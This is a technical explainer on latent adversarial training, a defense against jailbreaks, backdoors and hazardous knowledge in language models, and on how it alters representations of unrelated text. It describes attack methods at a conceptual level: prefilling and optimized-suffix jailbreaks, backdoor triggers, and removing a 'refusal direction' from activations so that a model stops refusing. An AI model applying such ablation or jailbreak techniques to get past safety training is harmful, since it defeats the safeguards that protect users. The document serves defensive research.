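# How latent adversarial training changes a language model's representations outside the behavior it targets

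## What latent adversarial training does and what counts as a side effect

Latent adversarial training (LAT) further trains a neural network to keep producing the right output even when something disturbs its internal computations. Researchers use it on language models to counter jailbreaks and backdoors, and to remove hazardous or copyrighted knowledge, which is called unlearning. Jailbreaks are prompts that draw out text a model's developers trained it to refuse. Backdoors are harmful behaviors that a hidden trigger phrase sets off. A training run's targeted behavior is whichever of these it is meant to change.

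LAT works on a model's internal representations, so it may also alter representations unrelated to its target, such as those involved in arithmetic or French grammar. These changes might explain why some models lose a little general ability after LAT. Nobody has published a layer-by-layer comparison of a language model's representations of unrelated text before and after LAT, so any conclusion about these changes has to rest on less direct evidence.

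### Activations, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a few dozen layers. Llama-2-7B-chat, the Meta model used in many LAT experiments, has 32. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called hidden activations, or latents, which give LAT its name.

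*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Later layers get their information from this sum.

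A language model computes new activations for every prompt, but its weights, which determine how each layer computes its output, stay fixed after training. Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Many LAT runs freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small update to each weight matrix formed by multiplying two thin matrices. In either case, the changes apply to every prompt, so a model fine-tuned only on requests for bomb recipes also uses the altered layers when it does arithmetic or writes French.

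### One training step

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a technique called LAT for image classifiers. Ordinary adversarial training alters the input, for instance by adding faint noise to a picture, and trains the network to classify it correctly anyway. Kumari and colleagues found that networks trained this way were still easy to fool with noise added to a hidden layer, so they also trained networks against that noise.

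Another reason to work on activations in language models is that they are continuous, so an optimizer can adjust them in small steps, which it can't do directly with discrete text tokens. Working on activations also takes less compute. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, a defense that searches for adversarial text.

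A LAT step begins by splitting the model at some layer. The lower part, the feature extractor *f*, turns a prompt *x* into residual-stream activations *f(x)*. The upper part, the decoder *g*, turns those activations into output probabilities. The adversary is an optimization procedure that searches for a perturbation δ, a set of numbers to add to *f(x)*, that makes the output bad. The length of δ must stay within a radius ε, because a large enough δ would disrupt any computation.

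The adversary searches using projected gradient descent (PGD). Each round computes which small change to δ would worsen the output fastest, makes that change, and shrinks δ back to length ε if it has grown longer than that. The weights stay fixed during the search. After a set number of rounds, the optimizer updates the weights so that the model gives the desired output with δ still in place. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one step consists of 16 rounds of PGD followed by four weight updates on the same batch. The next batch gets fresh perturbations. After training, users run the model without perturbations.

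LAT has an untargeted and a targeted form. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted one, in which the adversary only pushes the model away from the correct output *y*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of both halves and 𝓛 for the loss. The inner maximum is the adversary's search, and the outer minimum is the training. The formula doesn't specify any bad behavior. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that nobody had foreseen, and they say that resisting an attacker with access to the activations was not their goal. They reasoned that a perturbation inside the model could set off a harmful behavior without anyone having to find the prompt that triggers it.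 Some perturbations produce states that no real text would. To limit this, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values seen in the unperturbed batch.

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed the targeted form for cases where the developer can say what the bad output looks like. Each training example now has a desired completion *y* and an unwanted one *ỹ*. The adversary solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

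and so pushes toward the specific unwanted text, while the weight update lowers the loss on *y* under the same perturbation. In their jailbreak experiments both sides have two terms. The adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer and lowers that of the refusal, and the weight update does the reverse. Targeting seems to be worth the extra data. In their comparison the untargeted version held up about as well, or slightly worse, against most jailbreaks, but it did much worse against two kinds: attacks that write the opening words of the model's reply for it, and attacks that append an optimized string of tokens to the prompt.

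### The usual set-up

Most later work follows the recipe of Sheshadri and colleagues with small variations. They perturbed the residual stream at several layers at once, with a separate limit on the perturbation's size at each layer, because this typically worked better than perturbing a single layer. They used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 against jailbreaks and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 against backdoors. (Casper and colleagues had perturbed only layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat.) They perturbed only the prompt tokens because the adversary and the weight update use different completions.

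LAT is also rarely used alone. To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues add it to refusal training, and in some runs they also include adversarial training on the token encodings. For backdoors, they add it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two candidate responses. For unlearning, they add it to several methods, including gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the text to be forgotten.

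Training also includes retain data, benign text meant to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues used UltraChat, a collection of everyday chatbot conversations. With Llama 2, they interleaved LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations. With Llama 3, they used the conversations to apply a KL penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities diverge from those of a frozen copy made just before LAT. The KL penalty generally gave them better results. Both methods use unperturbed activations. They act on the model's outputs, so they constrain its activations only indirectly.

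Researchers were still using this recipe in 2026. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained low-rank adapters for 500 steps with a radius of 6, perturbing the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) perturbs four layers spread over the depth of the network, with eight rounds of PGD and a radius of 2, and uses both kinds of retain term. Merzouk and colleagues dropped retain data and trained on 66 short statements about personality. When the models differ, it is hard to tell whether a radius of 6 is a stronger treatment than a radius of 2. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is difficult to interpret or to choose on principle, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose theirs by trying a range of values.

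### Three things "changed" can mean

A collateral change is a difference between the trained model's activations and the starting model's on inputs unrelated to the targeted behavior. The starting model is usually already a chat model, so the effects of its earlier training do not count. This definition covers three different situations, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

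Take the prompt "17 + 25 =". Suppose that at some middle layer of the starting model, the residual stream at the equals sign encodes that the sum involves a carry, and that later layers use this to arrive at 42.

LAT may change the activation vector at the equals sign, perhaps by a lot. Any measure of distance will register the change, but it need not affect what the model does. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. Every activation would have new coordinates, but the model would still represent the carry and still answer 42. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a clean rotation, but it could easily add a constant offset that has little effect on later layers.

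A concept may also become harder to read out. Researchers test for this with a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that they train to detect a concept from activations, in this case whether there is a carry. After LAT, the probe might do worse even when researchers retrain it on the new activations, while the model still answers 42. Perhaps the model now stores the carry at the "25" token, which the probe does not read, or in a form that a linear classifier misses but later layers can use. The geometry must change for the probe to do worse, since identical activations would give identical results, but the change can be tiny if it falls in the few directions that matter to the probe. In the rotation example, the geometry changes a lot, but a retrained probe does as well as ever.

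Lastly, the model may use the concept differently. The activations at the middle layer could be identical to before, and the probe could detect the carry perfectly, while later layers, whose weights have changed, no longer use it. The model then answers 32, but a comparison at the middle layer alone would find nothing wrong. The model could also stop using the carry and still answer 42, if it comes to recall the answer instead of working it out. To detect that, a researcher has to edit the activations to remove the carry and see whether the answer changes as it did in the starting model.

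Of these, a change in use is most directly connected to lost ability. Geometry is the easiest to measure but the least informative about ability. A large distance between two sets of activations is a reason to look further, but on its own it is poor evidence of damage.

### Why a comparison needs a matched control

If a model's activations on unrelated text shift after LAT, the perturbations may not be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning shifts activations too.

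*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) documents this in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as absorbing false facts about baking cakes, with no adversary involved. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of general pretraining text through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations over the first five tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference encoded the fine-tuning's subject. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it answered ordinary chat prompts moved its answers toward that subject, such as cakes or risky investments. Removing the difference made the models better at predicting unrelated text, so it affected their outputs as well as the geometry of their activations. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly eliminated the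 difference.

LAT data is similarly narrow, since it often consists of harmful requests paired with refusals. Training on it will probably cause some shift on unrelated text even if the perturbations contribute nothing. To isolate their contribution, the LAT model should be compared with a copy of the starting model fine-tuned on the same data for as long, but without the adversary. The retain data also has to match, because unrelated text made a large difference in the cake experiments.

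A second useful control replaces the adversary's perturbations with random ones. Casper and colleagues used random perturbations of the same length, and Kumari and colleagues used random noise in the hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the classifier that Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned with random noise classified 47.0% of adversarially altered images correctly, compared with 47.1% after ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and 53.8% after LAT. In that experiment, the benefit came from choosing the perturbations adversarially. The same control could test whether side effects on unrelated inputs also depend on that choice.

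Several LAT papers already contain something close to a matched control. Sheshadri and colleagues trained backdoored models with DPO alone and with DPO plus LAT, both for 1,024 steps on batches of 16, and made similar pairs for unlearning. However, they compared the models' behavior, not their activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) compared the activations of a LAT model with those of two models given other kinds of safety training, but only for refusal, which is the targeted behavior itself.

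Even a well-matched control may change less than the LAT model because its task is easier. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with none of the plain harmful requests before any LAT. Training such a model on more refusals leaves it little to learn, so the control's weights may barely move. The adversary keeps the task hard for the LAT model, whose weights probably move further in the same number of steps. A larger shift in the LAT model's representations could then reflect only this larger change in weights. Comparing the two models at equal distance from the starting weights, as well as at equal numbers of steps, would help separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of moving the weights further.

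## What the training objective leaves free to change

In the usual LAT recipe, the loss uses only output probabilities, and no term compares the trained model's activations with the starting model's. We can therefore learn a good deal from algebra about which changes to unrelated activations the objective permits, but much less about which of them a real training run will make.

### How an update on one prompt reaches another

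Take a single weight matrix *W*, which turns an input vector *a* into *Wa*. When the optimizer trains on a harmful prompt, it computes an error signal *e*, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the matrix's output. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, e\, a^{\top}$$

On an unrelated prompt the same matrix receives some other input *u*, and its output changes by

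$$\Delta W\, u = -\eta\, e\, (a\cdot u)$$

The dot product *a·u* is zero when the two vectors are perpendicular and grows as they align. A training step on a request for a bomb recipe therefore changes how the model processes a French sentence in proportion to how much the two inputs overlap at that matrix. These changes add up over a run, and *u* is certain to be unaffected only if it is perpendicular to every input the matrix received in training. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, no nonzero vector can be perpendicular to 4,096 linearly independent inputs. Sixteen prompts of 50 tokens supply up to 800 inputs per step, so a handful of steps could supply that many independent inputs. The separate contributions may still cancel or be tiny. The Adam optimizer also rescales each weight's step individually, so the formula no longer holds exactly and the change can spread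 to inputs that had no overlap.

This is true of any fine-tuning, but LAT also adds a perturbation, δ. At a matrix downstream of the attack, the training input is roughly *a* + *δ*, so the change on the unrelated prompt becomes proportional to *a·u* + *δ·u*. A matched control has no *δ·u* term. If δ lies along directions that ordinary text also uses, training against it will disturb ordinary text, whereas if no real text occupies those directions, that part of the update does little to real inputs. Casper and colleagues' clipping of the perturbed activations probably makes the first case more common, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this.

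### Layers before and after the attack

When the adversary perturbs the residual stream just after layer *l*, training can change the layers before the perturbation as well as those after it. The attacked state is a sum, *h* + δ, and the optimizer keeps δ fixed while it updates the weights, so the gradient passes back through the addition unchanged and reaches every layer that helped to produce *h*. Accordingly, Casper and colleagues minimize over the weights on both sides of the perturbation. Attacking layer 4 of a 32-layer model trains all 32 layers, unless the developer freezes some of them.

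Layers after the attack receive disturbed inputs and learn to give the right output anyway. Layers before it receive clean inputs and can help only by changing the state to which δ is added, for example by making it longer. Each layer of a Llama model begins with RMSNorm, which rescales its input vector to a standard length. If training multiplied the token encodings and the output of every layer by some factor *c*, the stream would be *c* times as long everywhere, RMSNorm would remove the difference, and the model's outputs on clean text would stay the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero). But a perturbation of length ε would then have the effect that one of length ε/*c* had before.

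It follows from the algebra that the objective favors longer activations, because they weaken the adversary, and that a retain term based on outputs does not penalize them. Whether this happens in real runs is a guess. A few hundred steps with frozen token encodings could produce only a rough version of this change, perhaps by making early layers write larger vectors. Comparing the length of activations on unrelated text before and after LAT would be an easy test. A limit on δ that grew with the activations would remove the advantage of longer ones. Casper and colleagues tried limits normalized to the distribution of activations and found no clear difference in results, but they compared only clean performance and robustness.

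### What output-based retain terms hold in place

For a benign prompt *x* with recorded reply *y*, and with θ* standing for the frozen weights of the starting model, the two retain terms that Sheshadri and colleagues use against jailbreaks are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y\mid x) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

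The first retain term, ordinary fine-tuning, rewards the model for matching the recorded reply, even if the starting model would have given a different and better one. In that case the retain term itself changes the model. The KL term instead penalizes departures from the starting model's own predictions, so Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it might preserve ability better when the benign data is poor relative to the model being trained.

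The benign term in their backdoor experiments is looser than either. It applies the DPO loss to pairs of helpful and unhelpful replies. This loss depends only on how much the model's preference for the helpful reply has grown since the start of training, so both replies could become ten times less likely without changing it.

The KL term also comes in two directions. Sheshadri and colleagues' version mainly penalizes lowering the probability of tokens that the starting model rated likely. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reverses the order, which mainly penalizes raising the probability of tokens that the starting model rated unlikely. Both versions are zero only when the trained model's probabilities match the starting model's. Because they match at the start of training, the KL term has no effect on the first update and begins to oppose changes only after the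 outputs have moved.

A small example shows how much freedom either version leaves the hidden states. Let a layer's output be *h*, and let the next matrix compute *Wh*. Now rotate the output, so that *h′* = *Rh*, and counter-rotate the matrix, so that *W′* = *WR*ᵀ. Multiplying a rotation matrix by its transpose gives the identity, so

$$W'h' = W R^{\top} R\, h = W h$$

For example, if *h* = (3, 4) and *W* = (1, 2), their dot product is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives *h′* = (−4, 3) and *W′* = (−2, 1), whose dot product is 8 + 3 = 11 again. The output is unchanged, so the KL penalty is zero, even though the activation has moved by about 7.1, more than its own length of 5, and its cosine similarity with the old one is zero.

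Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that the same method works on an entire transformer that uses RMSNorm, the case Elhage and colleagues described. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before the normalization gives the same result as rotating after it, once RMSNorm's learned scales have been folded into the next matrix. The same rotation has to apply everywhere, from the token encodings to the final matrix that produces the predictions.

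A LAT run that leaves the token encodings frozen can't produce this complete rotation, but smaller versions are still possible inside the layers. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that the vectors an attention head passes along can undergo any invertible change of basis, as long as the head's output matrix undoes it. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that in Llama-style feed-forward blocks, one matrix can scale up a hidden unit while the next scales it down by the same factor. These changes alter activations within a layer but not the residual stream.

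The rotation shows what the retain term permits, but it is a poor predictor of what LAT does. Rotating the stream leaves the attack loss unchanged too, because the perturbations of length at most ε form a ball, and a ball looks the same after any rotation. The whole objective is therefore flat along that direction, so gradient descent does not push the model to rotate the stream. Lengthening the stream also leaves the clean outputs unchanged, but it weakens the attack, so the objective is not flat in that direction.

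### When outputs match only approximately

If a trained model's outputs exactly matched the starting model's on every input, the two models' final-layer vectors would be related by an invertible linear map, provided those vectors and the token vectors that each model compares them with span the whole space. A linear probe retrained at that layer would then do as well as before. In practice, a KL penalty leaves the outputs slightly different, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a very small KL divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee that their representations are close to linearly related.

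One construction starts from a model whose final-layer vectors form clusters, one for each most likely next token. A second model has the same clusters in shuffled positions, with the token vectors moved to match, so each context's final-layer vector is still close to the vector for its most likely next token. As the token vectors grow longer, both models give that token nearly all the probability, and the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The clusters stay where they are in each model, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

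A follow-up by the same group, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, asks how much protection survives if no token's probability ever falls below some floor τ. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and a small distance between two models' logits does guarantee similar final-layer representations, up to a linear map. The KL divergence limits that distance as follows:

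$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\; d_{\text{KL}}$$

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so τ can be at most 1/32,000, and the multiplier is at least 13.8 million. Even at a KL divergence of 0.01, which would look like excellent preservation, the bound allows a squared logit distance of about 138,000. Real models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which loosens the bound further. In experiments on image data, student networks trained to imitate a teacher by matching its probabilities under KL could lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept those concepts better.

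These results cover only the final layer, and they apply to LAT less directly than the theorems might suggest. A student network has to learn its own representations, whereas a LAT model starts as an exact copy of the model it is meant to resemble and moves a limited distance from it. A short fine-tuning run could in principle greatly rearrange the internal representations without changing the outputs, but this seems unlikely. Smaller losses like those in the student networks seem more plausible.

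The objective's retain terms apply only to text in the retain set. If that set consists of English chat, any protection for French grammar or arithmetic has to come from the weights and activations they share with English chat. Such protection is plausible, for the same reason that damage can spread from harmful prompts to other text, but no theorem establishes how far it extends.

### Losses that hold activations themselves

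Two related defenses put hidden states directly into the loss. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the ones the original model would have had. Their retain term is the distance between the two models' activations on benign text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \big\lVert h_{\theta^*}(x) - h_{\theta}(x)\big\rVert_2$$

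The rotation in the worked example had a penalty of zero under KL, but here its penalty would be 7.1. Any other movement of that size would have the same penalty, whether or not it affected the output.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works similarly. It pushes activations on hazardous text toward one fixed random vector and penalizes the squared distance that activations on other text, the retain text, move from their original values. In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues combine with LAT, this penalty has a weight of 1,200. The loss applies at a single layer, and training changes only that layer and the two before it. Later layers keep their original weights, so if activations on the retain text were perfectly preserved at the chosen layer, activations in all later layers and the model's outputs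 on that text would also be unchanged. Activations in the two earlier layers could still differ.

These penalties also have gaps. They too apply only to the retain data, and only at the layers the developer selects. Zou and colleagues raise their penalty's weight gradually from near zero, so it equals that of the harmful-text term only at the end of training. The penalties count distance equally in every direction, so a small movement that erases a concept is penalized less than a large one that does no harm.

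RMU combined with LAT shows that LAT does not require a retain term based on outputs. The adversary perturbs activations on the hazardous text, while the penalty on benign activations works as usual. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a similar hybrid of circuit breakers and LAT on models with 6.9 billion parameters, attacking six layers, from layer 5 to 30, with four rounds of adversarial search per training step. The hybrid performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone and tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better, so a penalty on benign activations is at least compatible with an effective latent adversary. This penalty should reduce collateral change on text like the retain data. Training two copies of a model against the same adversary with different retain terms could test how much it helps on other text.

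### What low-rank adapters limit

Because adapters leave the original weights frozen, they can sound like a guarantee that the original representations survive. They do survive in the sense that removing the adapter restores the starting model. While the adapter is in place, the model computes with the sum of the two:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Sheshadri and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 in several of their unlearning runs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of this rank has an *A* with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers and a *B* with 4,096 rows of 64. Together they contain 524,288 trainable numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

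The rank matters more for side effects than the count. *A* reduces every input to 64 numbers, one for each of its rows, and the adapter's output depends only on those numbers. An input perpendicular to all 64 rows passes through as if the adapter were absent. If an input points in a random direction, on average 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its squared length lies in the 64-dimensional space spanned by these rows. For about 95% of random inputs, the share is between 1.0% and 2.1%.

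These figures are exact for random vectors, but real activations probably overlap more, partly because they vary much more along some directions than others. Sheshadri and colleagues note this unevenness and try rescaling the adversary's limits to allow for it. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to compress models. They rotated each layer's activations to line up with the directions of greatest variation, then deleted the least important directions. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on their tests. If harmful and harmless text both rely on the same few strong directions, an adapter trained on one will respond to the other.

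Training also steers the adapter toward such directions. Under plain gradient descent, each update adds multiples of the adapter's inputs to the rows of *A*, so whatever those inputs all have in common builds up there. Prompts in a chat format share the markers around the user's message, and their activations probably share a large average component. If half the squared length of every activation lay along one common direction, and the adapter's input space included that direction, the overlap would be about 51% for any text.

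Assogba and colleagues offer a possible reason, still a hypothesis, why defenses struggle to be both effective and specific. Models may store more concepts than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so that many concepts share each dimension. An intervention aimed at one concept would then inevitably disturb others.

A small overlap does not guarantee a small effect, because *B* can amplify the 64 numbers it receives, and 1.6% of the squared length is still 12.5% of the length. The rank limit also applies only to the immediate change at one matrix, not to the total change in activations on unrelated text. If every layer has adapters, each adapter has its own 64 input directions, and an early change to the residual stream reaches all the later layers, where nonlinear operations can spread it well beyond 64 dimensions.

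Adapters and retain terms are separate safeguards, and Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on hazardous knowledge use them differently in two methods. Gradient ascent with LAT used rank-64 adapters, which restrict how each weight matrix can change, and retain terms based on outputs. RMU with LAT restricted changes to the feed-forward weights of three layers but trained those weights at full rank, and it penalized movement in activations on benign text. There is no general way to tell from the designs alone which method leaves unrelated representations more intact.

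### Targeted and untargeted adversaries

The form of the attack should affect how widely these changes spread. An untargeted adversary may use any perturbation that makes the correct output less likely, including one that ruins grammar or erases the topic of the prompt. To withstand it, the model has to protect computations that nearly all text relies on. A targeted adversary has to produce a particular bad answer in fluent language, so it needs to leave most of those computations intact. Its perturbations, and the weight updates that counter them, should therefore concentrate on whatever distinguishes refusing from complying.

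The training data may matter as much as the adversary's goal. In their image experiments, Casper and colleagues applied untargeted LAT to ordinary training pictures, so the updates came from inputs that would be unrelated to the target behavior in a targeted run. When targeted and untargeted LAT train on the same harmful prompts, the difference could be slight, because the easiest way to make a refusal unlikely may well be to make the model comply.

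The only direct comparison is evidence against the argument about fluency. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT harmed the general performance of Llama-3-8B-instruct less than targeted LAT did, though more than refusal training alone. Benchmark scores reflect representations only indirectly, and the untargeted adversary also produced a less robust model, so it may have harmed performance less because it changed the weights less. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more precisely targeted attack has narrower side effects. Comparing the two forms at equal robustness would help separate the effect of the adversary's target from the effect of its strength.

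## Direct measurements of activations in latent-adversarially trained models

Learning which of the permitted changes occur in practice requires recording a trained model's activations, and few researchers have done this. Those few were studying refusal and used harmless prompts mainly for comparison with harmful ones.

### Llama 2 before and after LAT

Abbas and Petrova compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two adapted versions. One had an adapter trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4, using the code that Casper and colleagues published. The other had an adapter trained against perturbations of the token embeddings, the vectors that encode the input.

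They gave each version 100 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a harmful prompt from AdvBench, a collection of requests that a chat model should refuse, and a harmless one from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. For example, one pair included a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities and a request for three tips on staying healthy. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to reply.

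Subtracting each harmless vector from its harmful partner gave 100 difference vectors. Abbas and Petrova analyzed these with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that a set of vectors mostly lies along. If the difference vectors are the rows of a matrix *D*, SVD factors it as

$$D = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of *V* are directions at right angles to one another, and the diagonal of Σ holds a size σ for each of them. The first direction, or component, accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length as any single direction can. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Component *k* has a share of

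$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The three models divided up as follows:

| Model | First component | Second component | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 45.8% |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 26% |

The main difference is in the second component, which is about four times as large in the LAT model as in the other two. In an early summary of the experiment, the researchers described refusal as more distributed in the LAT model, since it has two sizable components and the others have one. In the paper they call it more concentrated, which also fits the numbers, since the top two components together explain about three quarters of the total, compared with about half in the other models.

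What the components represent depends partly on whether the analysis subtracts the average difference before applying SVD, as many do. Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Without subtraction, the first component lies along the first axis, which holds 32 of the 34 units of squared length, or 94%, and represents what the two pairs have in common. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component lies along the second axis, which represents how the pairs differ. Abbas and Petrova state neither whether they subtracted the average nor which layer they used. The steep drop from 49% to 5% in the starting model suggests that they left the average in, but that is a guess.

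Even an average difference between harmful and harmless prompts reflects more than refusal, because AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in subject and style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) documents this problem in a comparison of questions that a model refused with questions that it answered wrongly. That average difference also reflected the questions' topics and how current they were. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart relied more on the tone and opening words of a refusal.

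The shares also show only relative sizes. Compared with the first component, the second nearly quadrupled under LAT and the remaining components together roughly halved. Those remaining components include whatever distinguishes one pair from another, such as the topics of the prompts. They could have shrunk because LAT made the model's last-token activations less specific to the topic, which would be a collateral change if it affected the harmless prompts. But the same percentages would result if the first two components had grown and the rest had stayed the same. Reporting the σ values would distinguish these cases.

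### A direction that works in both models

Abbas and Petrova also computed a refusal direction for each model, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at layer 14. Removing this direction from the residual stream at every layer and token tends to stop a model from refusing. With *r̂* as the direction scaled to length one, the intervention is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

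The researchers removed each model's own refusal direction and tested both models on 520 harmful requests. The starting model still refused 20.4% of them, and the LAT model refused 16.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that LAT made the model more vulnerable. The result was clearer when the researchers removed the LAT model's direction from the starting model, which then refused only 10.8%.

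This result suggests that the two models share a coordinate system, at least for this direction, even though a retain term based on outputs would permit LAT to rotate the residual stream. The LAT model's direction lowered refusal in the starting model more than the starting model's own direction did. If LAT had thoroughly rotated the residual stream, its direction would probably have had little to do with refusal in the starting model. The test is weak evidence about the thousands of other dimensions, and the published table gives only refusal rates, so some of the drop could come from garbled replies.

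### Two signs of wider change

Two of the findings may apply beyond refusal. The first comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the average activation and finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Abbas and Petrova plotted harmful and harmless prompts along the top two directions at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. The two groups appeared less separate in the LAT model, even at layer 2, which comes before the layer that the adversary perturbed.

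A two-axis plot leaves out most of a space with 4,096 dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts could be as easy to tell apart as before, but along a direction that is no longer among the two with the most variation. Some other variation, perhaps unrelated to harm, may have grown and displaced it. That would also be a collateral change, but a different one from losing information about harm. Testing a probe on new prompts could show whether the information was still there.

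The researchers also repeated the removal experiment with a direction computed separately at each layer. Layer 14 remained the most effective in all three models, which suggests that LAT did not move refusal elsewhere. At layers 2 to 4, however, the intervention caused the LAT model to give unusually many invalid responses, and the researchers reported that every response at layers 2 and 3 was invalid. They suggested that perturbing layer 4 during training might explain the result at that layer, but they had no explanation for layers 2 and 3.

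LAT can also change layers before the perturbation, so the activations at layers 2 and 3 may have shifted if the adapter covered them. It is less clear why removing a single direction there should ruin the model's output, since producing a coherent sentence has little to do with refusal. One possibility is that harm-related information in these layers had become entangled with information the model needs for any text.

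The removal method suggests a simpler explanation. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct do not sit near zero along the refusal direction. If harmless prompts average 5 along it and harmful ones average 7, removing the direction sets both to 0, a value that the model may never otherwise encounter. In early tests, Yu and colleagues saw significant losses in performance when they did this. They switched to a version that sets the value to the harmless average, 5 in this example:

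$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Perhaps LAT moved the activations for all prompts further from zero along the early-layer directions, so that removing those directions did more damage. That would still be a change in how the model represents ordinary text, but it could be a simple offset that does no harm unless it is removed. Repeating the experiment with the corrected formula would test this.

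The LAT model may also have been fragile before any intervention. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested another LAT version of Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 0.13 on harmless requests, compared with 0.78 for the starting model. All 520 requests in the removal experiment were harmful, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same intervention would garble answers to harmless requests.

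### Which side moved?

Most of these measurements start from a difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and such a difference cannot show which group LAT moved. Let μ_H and μ_S be the average activations of the starting model on harmful and safe prompts, and let training shift them by *s_H* and *s_S*. The new difference is

$$(\mu_H + s_H) - (\mu_S + s_S) = (\mu_H - \mu_S) + (s_H - s_S)$$

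The gap between the harmful and harmless averages shows only the difference between their shifts. Suppose that along some direction the harmful average starts at 10 and the harmless average at 2, and the gap grows from 8 to 10. The harmful average may have risen to 12 while the harmless average stayed at 2, which would confine the change to the targeted behavior. Or the harmless average may have fallen to 0 while the harmful average stayed at 10, which would be collateral change. The averages could also now be 112 and 102, in which case both have moved by far more than the gap between them.

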